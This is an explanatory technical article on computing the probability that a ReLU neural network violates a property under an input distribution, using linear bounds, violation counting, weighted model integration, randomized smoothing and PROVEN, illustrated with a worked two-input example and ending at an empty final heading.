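# The probability that a neural network violates a property under a given input distribution

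## Neural networks, properties and the share of inputs that violate them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, which a training procedure sets by fitting examples. Neural network verification tries to prove facts about the trained network. One of its standard test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft in which 45 small networks each turn five input numbers into scores for five pieces of advice. An engineer might want a guarantee that the advice "clear of conflict" never gets the top score in certain situations. Testing alone cannot provide this guarantee, because a finite test set cannot cover a continuous range of inputs.

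Researchers usually ask whether any allowed input violates the property. They can also ask what share of the allowed inputs violate it, or how probable a violation is when inputs follow a stated probability distribution, as they roughly do when a system is in use. The probability is a version of the share in which each input is weighted by how likely it is, and the methods for computing either one rely heavily on techniques developed for the first question.

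### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

Most of this literature deals with networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias, to get its preactivation z. The unit then outputs ReLU(z). The final layer normally outputs z without applying ReLU.

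A network with two inputs is enough to show how everything works:

f(x1, x2) = 1.5 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), with x1 and x2 each between −2 and 2.

The network has one hidden layer of two units, whose preactivations are x1 and x2. At the input (1, −1), the first unit outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and f equals 0.5.

A unit is on when its preactivation is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern records which units are on. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) call the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. The network is affine (a linear function plus a constant) on each region, because once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either copies its preactivation or outputs zero, and a chain of affine steps is affine. The running example has four patterns, one for each quadrant of the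 square. Where only the first unit is on, for instance, f is 1.5 − x1.

### Properties, counterexamples and verdicts

A property combines a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output. The input condition is often a box, that is, an interval for each input. If the requirement compares two outputs, say that the first must stay below the second, one can append a final unit that computes the second minus the first and require the result to be positive. A property of this kind therefore takes the form f(x) > 0 for every x in the region. An input in the region with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. The running network has the property f > 0 on the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] to satisfy, and it fails: at (2, 2) the output is −2.5. (Verification tools often report this outcome as "SAT", because they search for an input that satisfies the negated requirement. "UNSAT" is then the good news.)

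Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but showing that none exists requires a proof. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none for "unknown".

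A verifier is sound if its verdicts are never wrong, and complete if it reaches a verdict on every problem of its class given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Completeness can require far more computation. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that the yes-or-no verification question is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm answers it for all such networks in time polynomial in their size.

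*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network after small Gaussian noise is added to all its weights and biases. The hard cases therefore do not, in general, depend on contrived weights that a little noise would remove. The result concerns the worst choice of starting network, so it leaves open how hard verification tends to be for the networks people train.

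In practice soundness also has a small gap, because the proofs concern real numbers and computers round. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that their tool's guarantees hold only up to floating-point rounding, as with other leading tools. In the 2026 competition a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly. If its output missed the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a rival that claimed a proof. Rounding matters less for the size of a violation set than for whether one exists, because inputs that close to the boundary f = 0 usually occupy very little of the box, unless the network is nearly flat at zero.

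### Linear bounds

The number of activation patterns is the main obstacle to an exact answer. A unit is unstable if its preactivation can be negative for some inputs in the region and positive for others. Once every unstable unit has a fixed state, the network is affine and the remaining computation is easy, but U unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^U cases, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes. Most tools therefore begin by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, which takes less computation.

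Suppose a unit's preactivation z ranges over [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the unit just outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero, so in both cases a single line is exact. If l < 0 < u, the upper line is

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which joins the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). It lies above the ReLU everywhere in between because the ReLU's graph bends upwards. The lower line is αz, for any α between 0 and 1. Standard practice sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise; the α-CROWN method searches for the value that gives the best final bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls such bounds sound if they hold at every preactivation in the stated range, and both of these lines pass that test.

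To bound a whole network, a tool works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on f, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. The result is two linear functions of the input, one below f and one above it throughout the region.

In the running example both units have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Since f subtracts both ReLUs, the upper lines produce the lower bound:

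f(x1, x2) ≥ 1.5 − (x1/2 + 1) − (x2/2 + 1) = −0.5 − x1/2 − x2/2.

For the upper bound, α = 0 gives f ≤ 1.5, and α = 1 gives f ≤ 1.5 − x1 − x2. The lower bound is exact at the corner (2, 2), where it equals −2.5. At the centre of the box it is −0.5, well below f's value of 1.5.

The property would hold if the lower bound were positive over the whole box, and every input would violate it if the upper bound were zero or less throughout. Neither is true here, so a tool that decides from bounds alone has to split the box or fix some units and compute the bounds again.

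Bounds get looser in deeper networks, because the slack from one layer widens the ranges that enter the next. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers whose true output range is −33 to about 18.9. Plain interval arithmetic, which tracks only a smallest and largest value for each unit and is cruder than linear bounds, gives a range of −56 to 32.

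### What the verdict leaves out

Changing the constant in the running example from 1.5 to 3.9 gives a network that still violates f > 0 at (2, 2), so a perfect verifier returns the same answer for both networks. But the new network's violations fill only a small triangle in one corner, with an area of 0.005 out of 16, or about 0.03% of the box. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes yes-or-no verification for failing to distinguish a network with one small area of violations from one with many widespread areas.

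For the original network the violating area follows from the four pieces.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | f on this piece | Where f ≤ 0 | Violating area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1.5 | nowhere | 0 |
| on | off | 1.5 − x1 | x1 ≥ 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| off | on | 1.5 − x2 | x2 ≥ 1.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| on | on | 1.5 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 4 − 1.125 = 2.875 |

In the last row, the safe part of the quadrant is a right triangle with two sides of length 1.5, so its area is 1.125. The violation set, which is all the inputs in the box at which the property fails, has a total area of 4.875. Dividing this by the box's area of 16 gives a uniform fraction of about 30.5%.

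### Counting violations

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) formally defines #DNN-Verification as the problem of counting the inputs for which a given network violates a given property. Dividing this count by the number of allowed inputs gives what the paper calls the violation rate. Counting requires a finite number of inputs, so the paper assumes they lie on a grid, which can be as fine as the computer's number format allows.

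As the spacing of a regular grid over the box shrinks, the fraction of grid points in the violation set approaches the fraction of the box's volume that the set occupies. In the running example, a spacing of 0.5 gives 35 violating points out of 81, or 43.2%, while a spacing of 0.1 gives 33.4% and a spacing of 0.01 gives 30.8%. Later work sometimes omits the grid. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines its target directly as a ratio of volumes.

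The counting problem is #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where any proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem is #P-hard if every problem in #P reduces to it in polynomial time, so a fast exact method for counting violations would also give us a fast way to count, for example, the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist.

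The proof, in the appendix to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), starts from these formulas. Each is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The sum of these values equals the number of clauses if and only if every clause holds. If that output is treated as the violation, each satisfying assignment corresponds to one violating input, so the two counts are equal. The argument depends on inputs being 0 or 1. Fractional inputs such as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 also make the clause unit output 1, so the correspondence is no longer one-to-one. The proof therefore shows that counting violations over discrete inputs is hard, which is how the paper poses the problem.

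The 2024 paper on safe regions points out that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can be guaranteed to even approximate the count to within a constant factor. Methods that scale accept some chance of error instead.

The experiments in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* suggest that exact counting becomes too slow even on small networks. The exact counter took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. For the ACAS Xu networks, which also have five inputs, the paper uses a randomised method instead. The property tested requires that "clear of conflict" not get the top score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 34 of the 45 networks violate it. The method put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% for one of the 34 and between 0.45% and 5.01% for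 another, each with statistical confidence of at least 99%.

This is much more informative than a verdict of "violated". The paper lists ranking networks by safety as one use for such counts, but these two intervals overlap too much to show which network is safer.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also present the violation rate as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action. This is correct if inputs are uniformly distributed over the region, and for the network in the running example it gives a violation probability of 30.5%. If the inputs mostly have x1 and x2 below zero, where f is always 1.5, the violation set still has an area of 4.875, but the probability of a violation is much smaller. Computing that probability requires integrating the input density over the violation set.

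## Violation probability as a weighted volume

A continuous input distribution has a density p(x), which is large where inputs are common and small where they are rare. Integrating the density over a set gives the probability that an input lands in that set. For a network f with the property f(x) > 0 on a region R, the violation probability is therefore

P(violation) = ∫_V p(x) dx, where V is the violation set.

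*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes this integral as a measure of robustness. It argues that most applications tolerate some risk, so engineers mainly need to know whether the probability of a violation is acceptably low, and rarely whether it is exactly zero. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) describes the same kind of integral as a volume weighted by probability densities.

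If the density is constant on R, it equals 1/vol(R), because a density integrates to one. The integral then becomes vol(V)/vol(R), which is the uniform fraction. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, use the uniform distribution when a specification provides no more informative one. They also allow distributions that extend beyond R. Dividing the probability of a violation inside R by the probability of R then gives the probability of a violation among inputs in R.

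### The running example under two Gaussians

Suppose the two inputs of the network in our running example are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. To keep them inside the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], we use a truncated Gaussian, which discards everything outside the box and rescales the rest to total probability one. The box extends four standard deviations from the mean in each direction, so the truncation has little effect, and we ignore it at first for simplicity.

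Where both inputs are positive, the safe set is the triangle x1 + x2 < 1.5. This triangle is one quarter of the diamond |x1| + |x2| < 1.5. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2.

Rotating a Gaussian with equal standard deviations about its centre leaves it unchanged, so u and v are again independent with standard deviation 0.5. Since |x1| + |x2| is the larger of |x1 + x2| and |x1 − x2|, the diamond is the square in which |u| and |v| are both below 1.5/√2, or about 1.061. A Gaussian variable falls within this limit, which is 2.121 standard deviations from the centre, with probability 0.9661. The diamond's probability is therefore 0.9661 × 0.9661 = 0.9334.

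The other 6.66% of the probability lies outside the diamond, and by symmetry a quarter of it, 1.67%, falls where both inputs are positive. In the remaining violations, one input is at least 1.5 (probability 0.135%) and the other is below zero (probability one half). Either input can be the large one, so this adds 0.067% twice. The total is 1.801%, which truncation lowers to 1.795%.

If the Gaussian is centred at (1, 1) instead, the rotation no longer helps, because the diamond and the Gaussian have different centres. One has to integrate numerically along one axis, which gives about 75%.

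| Violating piece | Uniform | Gaussian centred at (0, 0) | Gaussian centred at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 1.5, second unit off | 6.25% | 0.07% | 0.32% |
| x2 ≥ 1.5, first unit off | 6.25% | 0.07% | 0.32% |
| both units on, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 17.97% | 1.66% | 74.55% |
| Total | 30.5% | 1.8% | 75% |

The network and its violation set are the same in all three columns, so a violation probability means little unless the input distribution is stated with it. How to choose that distribution is a separate question.

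### Value, bounds and threshold

A verification method can compute the value of the integral, bound it from below and above, or decide whether it lies below a threshold. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls exact calculation intractable for networks of realistic size and instead computes a range guaranteed to contain the value.

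Such a range can come from boxes. If a verifier proves that the property fails everywhere in some boxes and holds everywhere in others, and the boxes do not overlap, then

total probability of violating boxes ≤ P(violation) ≤ 1 − total probability of safe boxes.

In the running network, every input with x1 ≥ 1.5 or x2 ≥ 1.5 violates the property. With the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), this gives a lower bound of 0.26% on the violation probability. The box where both inputs are below 0.75 is safe and holds 87% of the probability. Adding the two safe boxes where one input is negative and the other lies between 0.75 and 1.5 lowers the upper bound to 6.4%. The true value is 1.8%.

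*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists probability stars, branch-and-bound and Dempster-Shafer structures (which bound probabilities without fixing a single distribution) as recent methods with guarantees. It calls probabilistic verification comparatively underdeveloped. Sampling can also produce an interval, but only with statistical confidence.

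Many papers set a threshold for the probability that a property holds. Mangal and Nori (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, require a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε under the input distribution. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) checks whether a property holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and Morettin and colleagues call the threshold k.

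Lower and upper bounds show whether the violation probability is above or below a threshold once both fall on the same side of it. In the example, the range from 0.26% to 6.4% shows that the probability is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%. Two more safe boxes, each with one input between 0 and 0.375 and the other between 0.75 and 1.125, lower the upper bound to 3.4%, which shows that the probability is also below 5%. Checking a threshold far from the true probability therefore takes much less work than computing the probability itself.

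If the threshold equals the true violation probability, the bounds can tighten forever without settling whether the network meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) excludes this case in its completeness proof. It also assumes that inputs on the boundary between satisfaction and violation have total probability zero. Neither assumption is very restrictive in practice, because one can make the requirement slightly stricter.

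### Violations with probability zero

An integral of exactly zero is nearly equivalent to the classical notion of a formally verifiable network, though Webb and colleagues equate the two. If the constant in the running example is 4 instead of 1.5, f is zero at (2, 2) and positive everywhere else in the box. The property f > 0 fails at that point, so a correct verifier must report a violation. But the point has no area, so every distribution with a density gives it probability zero.

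The two notions differ more if the density is zero on part of the region. For instance, if both inputs always lie between −2 and 0, the original network's violation probability is zero.

When the density is positive throughout the box, a violation probability of zero rules out every input with f < 0. A ReLU network is continuous, so any such input is surrounded by others with f < 0, and together they have positive probability. The only violations that can remain are inputs where f = 0. The same caveat applies to the remark by Morettin and colleagues that a threshold of k = 1 recovers ordinary verification.

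Whether a leftover point matters depends on how the inputs are chosen. Mangal and Nori observe that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. A random draw from a density almost surely misses (2, 2), but an attacker who can choose the input can submit that point.

### Rare inputs that hold all the danger

A second network, g(x1, x2) = 1 − x1 + ReLU(x1 − x2), equals 1 minus the smaller of its two inputs, so it violates g > 0 exactly when both inputs are at least 1. Suppose the decision also matters only for those inputs, say because they are the ones where another aircraft is close.

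Under the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), the violation probability of this network is 0.05%, or about one input in 1,900. That is about 35 times lower than in the running example, even though this network fails in every dangerous situation. At one input per second, the system would still meet a violation about every half hour on average. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) gives 10⁻⁷ as an example of a limit that a safety-critical application may need.

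It is more useful here to ask how probable a violation is given that both inputs are at least 1, and the answer is 100%. Morettin and colleagues' formulation allows this, because its precondition can restrict the inputs to the dangerous region. Webb and colleagues suggest letting the input distribution give more weight to inputs where a violation would do more damage, but the result is then no longer the frequency of violations in use. It seems cleaner to keep p(x) as it is and integrate p(x) multiplied by the damage from a violation at x, which gives the expected damage.

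### Unbounded inputs and a bounded box

A Gaussian variable can take any value, whereas most verifiers need a bounded input set. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a sampling toolbox, points to this difference between deterministic and probabilistic verification. The usual remedy is to analyse a large box B and treat everything outside it as unknown. If L and U are lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input lies in B and violates the property, then

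L ≤ P(violation) ≤ U + P(x outside B).

The upper bound must include the probability outside the box, because every input there might violate the property. This probability adds nothing to the lower bound.

If the Gaussian centred at (1, 1) is not truncated and the property must hold on the whole plane, violations inside the box have a probability of 71.8%. Another 4.5% of the probability lies outside the box, so the rule gives a range from 71.8% to 76.3%. The true value is at the very top of this range because practically all the outside inputs have a coordinate above 2 and so violate the property. Leaving out the 4.5% would give a false upper bound of 71.8%. The truncated Gaussian gives 75%, which is 71.8% divided by the box's probability of 95.5%. This figure is correct for the probability of a violation among inputs that fall in the box.

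Li and colleagues replace the Gaussian's unbounded support with a bounded set that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. Their bounds account for the probability outside this set without a separate correction, because the gap between them is one minus the probability of the boxes proven safe or unsafe. But their stopping rule considers only the probability of the undecided boxes, so the final gap can exceed the chosen tolerance by the probability outside the set.

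A 0.001% chance that the input falls outside the analysed box hardly matters when the violation probability is 1.8%. If the limit is 10⁻⁷, though, the region outside the box could alone contribute 100 times the limit. For two independent Gaussian input variables, a box that extends 4 standard deviations from the centre in each direction leaves out a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and one that extends 5.5 leaves out about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

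The method of Boetius and colleagues accepts unbounded intervals, so it doesn't need a box chosen in advance. It splits these intervals at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded pieces have so little probability that the algorithm stops selecting them.

### Why a density does not make the problem easier

A method that handles every allowed input distribution must also handle the uniform one. Boetius and colleagues conclude from this that probabilistic verification is #P-hard. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves #P-hardness even for binarized networks, whose inputs take only the values −1 and 1.

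Both results rest on counting discrete inputs. For continuous inputs there is a more direct argument. A convex polytope is a region that satisfies a list of linear inequalities a_i·x ≤ b_i, and Albarghouthi and colleagues note that computing the volume of even one such polytope is #P-hard. The network

f(x) = ReLU(a_1·x − b_1) + … + ReLU(a_m·x − b_m)

is zero if x satisfies all the inequalities and positive otherwise, so its violation set is the polytope itself. A fast exact method for the uniform fraction would therefore give fast exact volumes.

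A concentrated density can still help with a particular network. The safe box where both inputs are below 0.75 holds 87% of the probability under the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), but only 47% under the uniform distribution.

What a density does make harder is measuring the pieces. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per input. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Li and colleagues write the probability of the interval [a, b] as

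½ [erf((b − μ)/(√2 σ)) − erf((a − μ)/(√2 σ))],

where erf is the error function. Strictly speaking, *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) is right that even the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian has no closed form. In one dimension this is harmless, since standard software computes erf to nearly full machine precision.

When inputs are correlated, the probability of a box is generally not the product of its one-dimensional probabilities. Luo and colleagues point out that most correlated distributions have no analytical cumulative distribution function, which rules out methods that need the exact probability of each box. Gaussians are an exception because one can write a correlated Gaussian input as x = Az + μ, where the entries of z are independent standard Gaussians. Boetius and colleagues add this linear map to the front of the network and verify the combined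 network on z. However, a box in x usually becomes a polytope in z that is not axis-aligned.

The Gaussian case differs most from the uniform one when polytopes are slanted. A triangle's area is easy to calculate, but its Gaussian probability generally has no closed form. Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig (2019), in *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints*, review decades of work on such integrals and report that many specialised methods are feasible for at most a few tens of variables. The violation set of a ReLU network consists of polytopes, so a method must either integrate over them numerically, as probabilistic stars do, or cover them with boxes, which may require a great many boxes along a slanted boundary.

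### Weighted model counting and weighted model integration

Researchers in automated reasoning formulated this kind of problem in general terms before applying it to neural networks. Model counting means counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Weighted model counting gives each assignment a weight and adds the weights of those that satisfy the formula. If A is true with probability 0.3 and B is independently true with probability 0.6, the three assignments that satisfy "A or B" have weights 0.18 (both true), 0.12 (only A true) and 0.42 (only B true). Their sum, 0.72, is the probability that the formula is true.

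*Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (2020) notes that the weighted and unweighted problems are both #P-hard, but that tools for the unweighted one have scaled much better in practice. Adding true/false variables can turn weights into plain counts. For example, to represent a weight of 3/8, one adds three variables and allows three of their eight combinations. More precise weights need more variables. The paper reports that for the large queries that arise in neural network verification, users have to round the weights so crudely that the rounded problem approximates the original poorly.

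Weighted model integration extends the idea to formulas that also contain linear inequalities between real variables. Each consistent assignment of true or false to the statements in the formula restricts the real variables to a convex polytope. The method integrates a weight function over each polytope and adds up the results. For the running network, the statements include "x1 > 0" and "x2 > 0", and the assignments correspond to the four activation patterns. The sum is the violating area, 4.875, if the weight is 1 everywhere, and the violation probability if the weight is the input density.

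Morettin and colleagues explain that most exact solvers use piecewise polynomial weights because adding polynomials, multiplying them or integrating them over polytopes gives polynomials again. Suppose each input independently has the density 3(4 − x²)/32 on [−2, 2], which is highest at zero and falls to zero at the ends. Every integral then reduces to exact arithmetic, and the violation probability is about 16.4%. Gaussian weights usually require Monte Carlo integration, which gives only statistical guarantees, although piecewise polynomials can approximate any density arbitrarily closely.

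This framework's main attraction is that it is general. It can express random forests as well as ReLU networks, and the input distribution can itself be a learned model. However, Morettin and colleagues list several obstacles to using it on large systems.

### Symbolic analysis of ACAS Xu

In *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (2020), Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues applied an early version of this approach to ACAS Xu. They combined symbolic analysis, which describes sets of inputs by constraints, with methods that measure the probability that an input satisfies those constraints. They did this because statistical analysis may underestimate the effect of improbable inputs that lead to bad behaviour.

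*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account and presents a tool called SpaceScanner. The tool runs the network on a concrete input and collects constraints that describe the network's response. For a ReLU network, these constraints can come from the activation pattern, and they hold for every input with the same pattern. The tool can therefore skip inputs whose response it has already seen. It then bounds the probability that an input satisfies each set of constraints. Users can stop it at any time and still have sound bounds, which tighten as it explores more patterns.

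The number of patterns limits the size of network this approach can handle. Luo and colleagues tested their method on a small ACAS Xu network with one hidden layer of five units, which has 32 possible patterns, and estimated the probabilities of six. Boetius and colleagues later reran Converse and colleagues' ACAS Xu study of robustness to noise and solved its problems in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner.

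## Robustness to random noise and certificates from linear bounds

One common choice of input distribution is a single given input plus random noise. The input might be a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and the noise might come from a camera sensor or from rounding the pixel values. Local probabilistic robustness is the probability that this noise leaves the network's decision unchanged. If the network assigns class c to the input x0, and N is the noise, it is

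P(the network assigns class c to x0 + N).

The probability that a network keeps its decision when random noise is added to an input x0 is one minus the violation probability under a distribution centred at x0. For example, Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, add Gaussian noise to a correctly classified image and ask whether the network keeps its decision with probability at least 95%. The answer applies only to that image and may be very different for another image of the same object.

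In the running example, the Gaussian centred at (0, 0) with standard deviation 0.5 describes noise around x0 = (0, 0). Its violation probability of 1.8% means a local probabilistic robustness of 98.2%. (The noise in this section is not truncated.)

### Worst-case robustness and randomized smoothing

Worst-case robustness requires the decision to stay the same under every change to the input up to some size ε. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box of half-width ε around x0. In the running example, the property holds throughout this box when ε is below 0.75. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 moves the input outside the box of half-width 0.75 about a quarter of the time, but the property still holds for most of those inputs.

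If the noise can never leave a box in which the network is robust, the local probabilistic robustness is 100%. But a probability slightly below 100% doesn't imply worst-case robustness, because an attacker can search for the rare noise that causes a violation.

An experiment in *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the two notions can differ. It attacked each of 100 correctly classified images with up to 300,000 random draws of noise, and the attack succeeded if any draw changed the classification. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, noise that moved each pixel up or down by a quarter of the pixel range succeeded on 72% of the images. On a similar network with sigmoid units instead of ReLUs, it succeeded on all of them. The paper describes these results as misclassification rates of up to 100%, which is easy to misread as the probability that a single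 draw causes an error. If noise changes a decision once in 100,000 draws on average, an attack with 300,000 draws succeeds about 95% of the time, even though the local probabilistic robustness is 99.999%.

Randomized smoothing also adds noise to inputs, but it does so to replace the network with a new classifier, whose answer at x is the class the network most often assigns to noisy copies of x. Some versions average the network's scores instead. Weng and colleagues stress that this changes the prediction rule. For example, at (1.45, 0) the network in the running example outputs 0.05, so the property holds. Noise with standard deviation 0.5 causes a violation there about 59% of the time, so the smoothed classifier gives the opposite answer.

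In return, the smoothed classifier comes with a guarantee against worst-case change. The noise around one input overlaps heavily with the noise around a nearby input, so a large majority at one cannot become a minority at the other. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, a majority of p guarantees the smoothed answer within a Euclidean distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. In the running example, the majority of 98.2% at (0, 0) gives a distance of 1.05. The number p is simply the original network's local probabilistic robustness, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and covers every change within that distance. Someone who deploys the original network cannot rely on it.

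### From linear bounds to a probability

Weng and colleagues' method, PROVEN, bounds the local probabilistic robustness of the original network. It reuses the linear bounds that verifiers already compute for worst-case robustness.

Let c be the class that the network assigns to x0, and let t be one rival class. The margin

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x)

is the score of class c minus the score of class t, so c beats t when g(x) > 0. A tool such as CROWN (a standard program for linear bounds) supplies two linear functions L and U with

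L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the box.

Suppose for now that the noisy input X = x0 + N always stays in the box. Whenever L(X) is positive, g(X) is positive too, and whenever g(X) is positive, so is U(X). Therefore

P(L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(U(X) > 0).

The same argument works for any threshold a in place of zero. The cumulative distribution functions therefore satisfy F_U(a) ≤ F_g(a) ≤ F_L(a), which is the core of PROVEN's main theorem.

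The distribution of g(X) is hard to compute, because g may have an enormous number of linear pieces. L(X) is much easier to handle, since it is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Write it as L(x) = A·x + d, where A is the list of coefficients. If X is Gaussian with mean x0 and covariance matrix Σ, then L(X) is also Gaussian, with

mean μ = A·x0 + d and variance s² = A Σ Aᵀ.

The probability that L(X) is positive is then Φ(μ/s). This formula also covers correlated noise, because Σ includes the correlations. Replacing L's coefficients with U's gives the probability that U(X) is positive.

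For the running example on the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], the lower bound L = −0.5 − x1/2 − x2/2 has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.354, so P(L > 0) is 7.9%. The upper bound U = 1.5 − x1 − x2 has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.707, so P(U > 0) is 98.3%. PROVEN therefore places the local probabilistic robustness between 7.9% and 98.3%, and the true value is 98.2%.

The upper figure is so close because most violations occur where both units are on, and U equals f there. The lower figure is poor because the line that replaces each ReLU in L is 1 too high at zero, where the noise is most concentrated.

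### Bounded noise and Hoeffding's inequality

For non-Gaussian noise, the distribution of L(X) depends on the shape of the noise distribution in every coordinate. If the coordinates are independent, one can find the density of L(X) by convolving the densities of the terms in its sum. Weng and colleagues recommend this only when there are few inputs.

For larger inputs they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent, bounded variables strays far from its mean. Suppose each coordinate of the noise is independent, has mean zero and lies between −ε and ε. The i-th term of the sum then stays within ε|A_i| of its mean. If μ is positive, the inequality gives

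P(L(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²)),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. If μ is zero or negative, the method guarantees nothing. Weng and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric about zero, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this.

The inequality holds for every noise distribution that fits this description, so it can be very loose for a particular one. In the running example with ε = 1, the lower bound is L = 0.5 − x1/2 − x2/2, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that L is positive with probability at least 22%. With uniform noise, L is positive 87.5% of the time and f is positive 96.9% of the time. If the noise instead moves each input up or down by exactly 1 with equal probability, both are positive 75% of the time.

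Hoeffding's inequality is much more useful with many inputs. A worst-case guarantee from L requires

μ > ε(|A_1| + … + |A_n|),

because an attacker can push every coordinate in the harmful direction. A guarantee of 99.99% requires only μ ≥ 4.29 ε‖A‖. For 784 inputs with coefficients of equal size, the sum in the worst-case condition is 28‖A‖, or 6.5 times as much. Independent random pushes mostly cancel. With 18 inputs or fewer, though, the sum is at most 4.25‖A‖, so Hoeffding's inequality at this level can never beat the worst-case condition.

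The formula requires the noise to be independent across inputs. The 2019 version of *PROVEN* says the result extends to correlated noise if the weighted sum is symmetric, but this cannot be right as stated. Suppose a single coin flip decides whether all 784 pixels go up by ε or all go down by ε, as a crude model of a change in lighting. The weighted sum is symmetric, but if the coefficients are equal, L falls by 28ε‖A‖ half the time. Under the formula, the probability of a fall of even 4.29ε‖A‖ would be at most 0.01%.

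### Several rival classes

PROVEN's theorem compares class c with one rival t. The decision stays the same only if c beats every rival, so a guarantee for the decision must combine all the comparisons. The union bound does this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Writing L_t for the lower bound on the margin over class t,

P(decision unchanged) ≥ 1 − Σ_t P(L_t(X) ≤ 0).

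With ten classes there are nine rivals. If PROVEN guarantees 99.99% against each of them, the guarantee for the decision is 99.91%. To guarantee 99.99% overall, one can allow each rival a ninth of the permitted 0.01%. This raises the factor in Hoeffding's condition from 4.29 to 4.78, and with 200 classes it would be 5.39. The factor grows slowly because it depends on the number of classes only through the square root of a logarithm.

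The union bound counts a noisy input twice if two rivals beat c on it, so it can overstate the risk. Avoiding this would require the joint distribution of all the lower bounds, which is much harder to compute. Weng and colleagues state their results using the bound for a single rival, so the guarantee against all rivals may be slightly weaker than the 99.99% they report.

### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR

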